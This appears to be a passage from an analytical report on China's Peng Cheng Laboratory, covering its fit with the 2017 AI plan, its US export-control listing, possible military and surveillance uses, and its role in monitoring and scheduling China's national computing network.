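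The laboratory's work matches the plan least well in basic theory. The plan lists eight areas of basic theory, including brain-inspired computing and machine learning from small samples. Gao names brain-inspired computing and the theory of deep learning as uses for Cloud Brain II, but reports no discoveries in either. The laboratory's *Nature* paper of February 2026, on joining optical fibre and wireless links, fits a different part of the plan, which calls for faster networks with less delay. Shenzhen now wants Cloud Brain III to support research on the theory of very large neural networks, which would bring the laboratory closer to the plan's goals for basic theory.

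### The US Entity List and military use

The United States added the laboratory to its Entity List, which subjects organisations to special export controls, on 6 January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), a US Commerce Department rule, lists it as "Peng Cheng Laboratory" and gives five other names for it. One is "Shenzhen Provincial Laboratory of Cyberspace Science and Technology", which supports the view that the laboratory grew out of the provincial scheme of 2017.

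The bureau gives the same reasons for listing seven Chinese organisations, most of them in optics. It accuses them of acquiring or trying to acquire American goods "in support of China's military modernization", and says they have ties to activities such as developing hypersonic weapons, modelling weapons damage and "otherwise supporting China's military-civil fusion efforts". Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology and resources between civilian and military bodies. The bureau does not say which of these activities involve Peng Cheng. It was more specific about some other companies listed the same day, accusing one of supplying missiles to the Chinese military. The listing is firm evidence of the US government's conclusions but gives almost no detail about the laboratory's actions.

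Companies now need a licence to send the laboratory goods covered by US export rules, whether from the US, from another country or within China, and officials will normally refuse it. The laboratory therefore has little chance of legally buying Nvidia's AI chips. The rule does not cover Chinese chips unless their use of American technology brings them under US jurisdiction. The immediate effect on the Cloud Brain was probably modest, since the laboratory had chosen Huawei's chips five years earlier. The listing may have had a greater effect on the laboratory's access to American instruments, components and software.

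MERICS argues more broadly that the laboratory's work supports military-civil fusion. Besides the cyber range, it cites research on AI and networks that could serve aircraft and unmanned vehicles, and work on generating media content that could help with information operations. It also argues that Gao's research on "city brains", AI systems for managing cities, could strengthen mass surveillance. MERICS describes potential uses of the technology but does not document a particular weapon or military operation that used it, and its article includes no response from the laboratory.

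Gao's slides partly support the point about surveillance. They show public security as an application of the laboratory's image model, and list the police among the organisations that might share data on its platform. The laboratory also helped build a large data set for re-identification, which means recognising the same person or vehicle on different cameras. The police are an obvious potential customer for this technology, though it also has ordinary uses in traffic management.

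The 2017 plan calls for military and civilian users to share AI platforms of all kinds, which makes military use of Cloud Brain II more plausible. If the machine is one of those platforms, military access would be consistent with the plan. But the plan applies to the whole country, so it is not evidence that the armed forces have used this machine.

### Did the laboratory follow the plan?

The plan probably helped the laboratory win support, but other motives explain many of its choices. Gao presents Cloud Brain II as a way to raise the Greater Bay Area's standing in AI research and meet Shenzhen's demand for AI applications, as well as to serve national strategy. The machine was also a showcase for Huawei. In SHINE's announcement, Hou Jinlong, then a senior vice-president, linked the project to the company's new strategy of selling Kunpeng and Ascend processors together.

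The plan had even less influence on the language models. The State Council wrote it before large language models existed, and gave more space to subjects such as swarm intelligence and unmanned vehicles. Gao compares PanGu's size and openness with those of GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that the American company OpenAI announced in 2020. The laboratory is much more likely to have trained a 200-billion-parameter model because of GPT-3 than because of anything in the 2017 plan.

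The plan and the laboratory's other interests align most closely on chips. In 2017, the State Council named high-end chips as one of China's weaknesses. Huawei wanted buyers for its own chips, and the laboratory needed a large computer. The laboratory would probably have built an AI computer even without the plan, since its first one used Nvidia chips.

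## What does the laboratory do in East Data West Computing and the national computing network?

Peng Cheng Laboratory's clearest role in the national computing network is to monitor it. The laboratory hosts a test platform that tracks roughly two-thirds of China's AI computing capacity. Its own machines make up about 0.5 per cent of that capacity, and it has no known power to tell other data centres which jobs to run. The National Data Administration leads the work on the platform, while two ministries and the state telecom companies have their own networks.

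### Which work can move west

The National Development and Reform Commission set out the design of East Data West Computing in 2021. Four of its eight hubs are in Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia, where land and energy are cheap. The other four serve large populations around Beijing, the Yangtze delta, Chengdu and Chongqing, and the Pearl River Delta. Guangdong's data-centre cluster is in Shaoguan, north of Guangzhou, so the laboratory's machines in Shenzhen are outside it. *How is China's "Eastern Data Western Compute"(东数西算) developing?*, published in the newsletter sinocities, puts the planned cost at 400 to 500 billion yuan. The newsletter had traced about 240 billion yuan of completed or planned investment by May 2024.

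Under the 2021 plan, where a job can run depends largely on how much delay it can tolerate. One-way network delay should be no more than 10 milliseconds in the hubs near big cities and 20 in the remote ones. The commission therefore gave the western hubs work that can wait, such as background processing, offline analysis and backups. Financial trading and other urgent work stay close to their users.

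AI fits this scheme fairly well because training can run far away. Some work that seems urgent can also be done remotely. People's Daily describes a Hubei hospital that gets a first AI analysis of a CT scan in under 10 seconds. China Mobile's Hubei branch says its network can reach all eight hubs from Wuhan in 10 milliseconds, which would be a tiny part of that wait.

The programme has changed where companies build data centres. Qingyang, in Gansu, had no large server halls in 2021. It had more than 110,000 PFLOPS of computing capacity by the end of 2025 and expects to pass 200,000 by the end of 2026. By March 2026 the eight hubs had over 80 per cent of the country's AI computing capacity. However, that figure includes the eastern hubs and does not measure the work the machines do.

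The central government set the goal of a national integrated computing power network later, in opinions issued in 2023. By then, regions had built many centres separately and to different standards. Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026) calls the result "computing silos". The original programme mainly dealt with where to put data centres, whereas the network is meant to let a customer in one region use a machine in another.

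### How a job finds a machine

Suppose a university in Shenzhen wants to train a model on 10 terabytes of data. The scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines, first has to know which machines are available. Each computing centre therefore registers its machines and keeps reporting their capacity and load. Under one official scheme, *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, each computing resource also gets a standard identification code that other systems can look up.

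The university then states its requirements. Zhang Huawei, who manages China Mobile's scheduling product, told People's Daily that the main ones are urgency, budget and type of chip. If the program was written for Nvidia's processors, many sites may be unsuitable.

Next, the scheduler compares those requirements with the load at each centre and picks one or more sites. *Intelligence-Endogenous Management Platform for Computing and Network Convergence* (2023), a technical paper on such a system, explains that ordinary internet routing methods cannot do this directly. A router finds a path to an address it already has, but the scheduler also has to choose the destination, taking into account the deadline and the machines at each site.

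Finally, the data and the task are sent to the chosen centre, and the result comes back. Over a link of 10 gigabits a second, the university's 10 terabytes would take a little over two hours to arrive. That is acceptable for a week-long training run but wasteful for a ten-minute job. For large jobs, the capacity of the link can matter much more than the delay.

### C2NET and the joint laboratory with China Telecom

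China Computing Net (C2NET) is Peng Cheng Laboratory's own project to make computing centres in different cities work as one resource. The abstract of *中国算力网*, a Chinese journal article on the project, lists its main elements as fast links, unified management and on-demand scheduling across different kinds of machine. It describes C2NET as "initiated under national strategies" such as East Data West Computing, but names no ministry that assigned it, so the laboratory probably started the project itself and fitted it to national plans. The abstract gives no starting date or list of member centres, so it is better evidence of C2NET's design than of its size.

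The one sign of a working branch is a report in 贵阳日报 (2026) that a data centre near Chengdu has joined a scheduling platform called 中国算力网（西部）. This is C2NET's Chinese name with "West" added. The centre's operator has put about 10,000 PFLOPS on a scheduling platform, and when a technology company sent in an urgent training job, staff found machines for it. The newspaper does not connect the platform with the laboratory, and another organisation could be using the name, since it just means "China computing network".

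*PCM*, a project on the laboratory's code server, handles different machines by using separate schedulers for AI jobs, cloud services, supercomputing and virtual machines. Its developers describe it as a "non intrusive" layer on top of existing clouds, which suggests that each centre can keep its own system. PCM addresses much the same problem as C2NET, although its project page does not mention C2NET. A layer like this can send a program to a centre with suitable chips, but the program would still need to be converted to run on other chips.

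Peng Cheng has research staff but few data centres, and its partnership with China Telecom could help fill that gap. On 29 April 2025 the laboratory and the company's cloud business, Tianyi Cloud, opened a joint laboratory on computing networks at a conference in Fuzhou. China Telecom's chairman, Ke Ruiwen, attended. Tianyi Cloud said it would contribute its strengths in industrial applications and marketing, while Peng Cheng would contribute basic research. The announcement included no budget, staff numbers or specific projects. Tianyi Cloud has its own scheduler, Xirang (息壤), so it has a commercial interest in how the national network develops.

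### The test platform

The laboratory's strongest link to the national network is the monitoring and scheduling platform in Shenzhen. The platform is a trial system, and its full name in the Chinese version of the newspaper's report, in 人民日报 (2026), includes the words "test and verification" (试验验证). The National Data Administration has not yet deployed the full system.

In June 2026, People's Daily reported that the platform monitored 1.37 million PFLOPS of AI computing, about 72 per cent of the national total. It covered all ten clusters and some centres outside the hubs. Deng Qing, who is in charge of the computing network's "ecosystem" at the laboratory, said the system shows how much AI capacity each region has. Deng added that schedulers also need real-time data on load and utilisation, because chip types vary so much.

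If 1.37 million PFLOPS is 72 per cent of the national total, that total was about 1.9 million PFLOPS. Cloud Brain II, with 1,000 PFLOPS, made up about 0.05 per cent of it, if both figures use the same numerical precision.

The total had grown to 2.185 million PFLOPS by the end of June, 177 per cent more than a year earlier, according to a Ministry of Industry and Information Technology official quoted by CCTV News (2026). 第一财经's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026), citing the National Data Administration, reported that the test platform was monitoring 1.45 million PFLOPS by late August. That is about 66 per cent of the June total. The platform therefore covered more capacity than before but probably a smaller share of the total, although the two agencies may count capacity differently.

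The administration gave its August figure at 16-bit precision, as is Cloud Brain II's 1,000 PFLOPS. The ministry's total has no stated precision, so the shares below are approximate. The table also includes another Shenzhen cluster, built entirely with Chinese chips, which Global Times' *Shenzhen powers up new intelligent computing cluster* (2026) covered in March.

| System | AI computing (PFLOPS) | Share of 2.185 million PFLOPS |
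|---|---|---|
| Cloud Brain II | 1,000 | 0.05% |
| Cloud Brain III, part on trial | 10,000 | 0.5% |
| Cloud Brain III, complete | 16,000 planned | 0.7% |
| Separate Shenzhen cluster, 2026 | 11,000 | 0.5% |
| All capacity that the test platform monitors | 1,450,000 | 66% |

### From monitoring to scheduling

A platform may be able to monitor machines without being able to assign work to them, as in Ningxia, one of the eight hubs. Ningxia's regional platform joined the national test platform around the start of September 2026, three months after the People's Daily report. It could already report monitoring data in real time, and the basic functions of its scheduling module were running. But engineers were still testing the connection to the national scheduler, according to China News Service's *宁夏算力监测调度平台接入全国一体化算力网* (2026), so the national platform was not yet ready to allocate work to Ningxia's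 machines.

Even when the connection works, the data centre's owner and the customer normally still have to settle the price, whether the job is accepted and who takes responsibility for the data. There is no public evidence that the laboratory can overrule either of them.

The National Data Administration also brought more than 20 other organisations that schedule computing into the test on 28 August 2026. They include a computing institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, China Mobile's cloud company, Tianyi Cloud and a Guizhou state data company (雷, 2026, *打通算力孤岛破解调度壁垒 超20家主体入驻全国一体化算力网监测调度试验验证平台*).

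The national supercomputing network, which sells access to many computing centres through one website, joined on the same day at the administration's invitation. 钛媒体 (2026), a technology news site, reported that the network's tasks in the trial include building and running a scheduling platform, connecting it to the monitoring system and setting technical standards, so at least some of the scheduling work has gone to an organisation other than Peng Cheng. The same report describes the test platform as the National Data Administration's, which suggests the laboratory hosts the system on the agency's behalf.

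Peng Cheng's role in the full platform is still unclear, and People's Daily does not name an operator. The laboratory has an advantage because it already runs the monitoring system. However, running a national service every day is different from testing one, and a telecom company or a government data centre might be better suited to it.

### The other networks

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has its own monitoring system, the China Computing Platform. Ten provinces had connected to it by August 2025, and the goal was to include all 31 by 2028, according to *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform* (Zhu, 2025). 人民邮电报 (2026), a telecom industry newspaper, reported in September 2026 that all 31 had joined, about two years early. The platform is also a marketplace with more than 10,000 registered business users and over 2,000 computing products.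 Nationwide scheduling is still listed as a next step, so the ministry, too, can monitor computing resources across the country but cannot yet allocate them nationally.

The ministry has also approved 17 regional nodes in a related system for linking computing centres, which are meant to handle registration, trading and task scheduling themselves. China therefore has two national monitoring systems under two agencies, and Peng Cheng hosts the newer agency's system. Its importance will depend partly on how the agencies divide the work or combine their systems.

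Telecom companies have more direct control. They own data centres and the fibre between them, and the three big state operators are expected to lead construction under the East Data West Computing plan. In 2025 China Mobile said it could schedule a sixth of the country's computing resources, through a network with 21 AI computing centres and three national supercomputing centres, according to Laoyaoba (2025). This is the company's own claim, but being able to assign computing capacity to jobs is a stronger form of control than monitoring it.

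The best evidence of heavy use comes from the national supercomputing network, a project of the Ministry of Science and Technology. 杨 (2026) reported in *国产算力,撑起AI产业脊梁* that the network had served more than a million users and run 196 million jobs by the end of 2025. Its core node in Zhengzhou began a trial in February 2026 with over 30,000 Chinese AI chips and had 60,000 by April, according to Xinhua's *China activates its largest scientific intelligent computing cluster* (2026). A user can describe a task in ordinary language, and an AI agent divides it into steps, chooses models and finds machines.

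The Zhengzhou node's capacity is also easy to misread. Cao Zhennan, of a national research centre for high-performance computers, said that the node equals a fifth to a quarter of China's total computing power in 2025. Cao was almost certainly using a different measure from the one behind the national figure for AI capacity, perhaps one for scientific computing at higher precision. AI capacity was 1.59 million PFLOPS at the end of that year. A fifth of that is about 318,000 PFLOPS, which would require each of the node's 60,000 chips to be about 20 times as fast as the Ascend 910 chips in Cloud Brain II.

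Purple Mountain Laboratory in Nanjing (Zijin Mountain in some translations), another state laboratory, leads work on the links between centres. It led construction of CENI, a test network with 13,000 kilometres of fibre across 13 provinces. CENI's chief scientist, Liu Yunjie, reports no lost data and a delay that varies by less than 20 microseconds, even at full load (Bork, *China tests CENI, its new data highway*). The total delay is much longer, since light needs about 2.5 milliseconds to cover 500 kilometres of fibre. CENI could carry data for a scheduler like the one Peng Cheng is testing.

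### One scheduler or a market?

The main argument for scheduling computing across regions is that existing machines sit idle. 杨 reports that many supercomputing and AI centres have spare capacity while industry is short of computing, because supply does not match demand or because hardware and software are incompatible. Better scheduling can help match supply to demand, but it can do little about incompatibility until someone adapts the software.

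Estimates of wasted computing capacity come mostly from companies that sell a remedy. Fang Lei, the chairman of a Chinese AI cloud company, told China Securities Journal (2026) that most customers other than the makers of large models rarely use more than 20 per cent of their AI chips' capacity in a single line of business. Fang's company charges for computing used rather than hours rented. In Zhengzhou, a vice-president at a subsidiary of the computer maker Sugon said that coordination between centres had raised utilisation across the network from under 50 per cent to full. Both figures are plausible, but neither is an independent national measurement. None of the reports on the test platform gives the number of jobs it has moved between centres.

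Another unsettled question is whether the network needs a single authority to schedule jobs. China Mobile's Zhang told People's Daily that this and how to share the income would have to be solved in practice. Zhang favours a market in which buyers and sellers find each other and arrive at a price. China Mobile has an obvious interest in that answer, since a central scheduler could take decisions away from its own scheduler. But the argument still has merit, because a data centre's owner has paid for the machines and has little reason to give up control of them without a clear return.

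Gao, however, likes to say that using computing should be as convenient as using electricity. This comparison suggests central control, since power grids rely on central dispatchers who tell generators when to run. The C2NET abstract is more ambiguous because it calls for a system that integrates computing "like a power grid" but operates "like the internet", where no central body decides who handles which traffic.

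Official policy currently leans towards a market. *算力互联互通行动计划*, the industry ministry's plan for linking computing centres, follows the principle "market-led, government-promoted" (市场主导、政府推动). Its goals are to match supply with demand across owners, chip types and regions by 2026, and to connect most public computing resources through standard links by 2028. 贵阳日报 reports that Li Chao, of the National Development and Reform Commission, has also promised stronger monitoring and "market-based scheduling" (市场化调度).

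Peng Cheng would still have a useful role in a computing market. Customers need reliable information about which machines are free, and they may not trust a telecom company to report fairly on its competitors. The laboratory is a more neutral source because it has much less computing to sell than the big operators. Its platform would then work more like a public price and availability service than the control room of a power grid.
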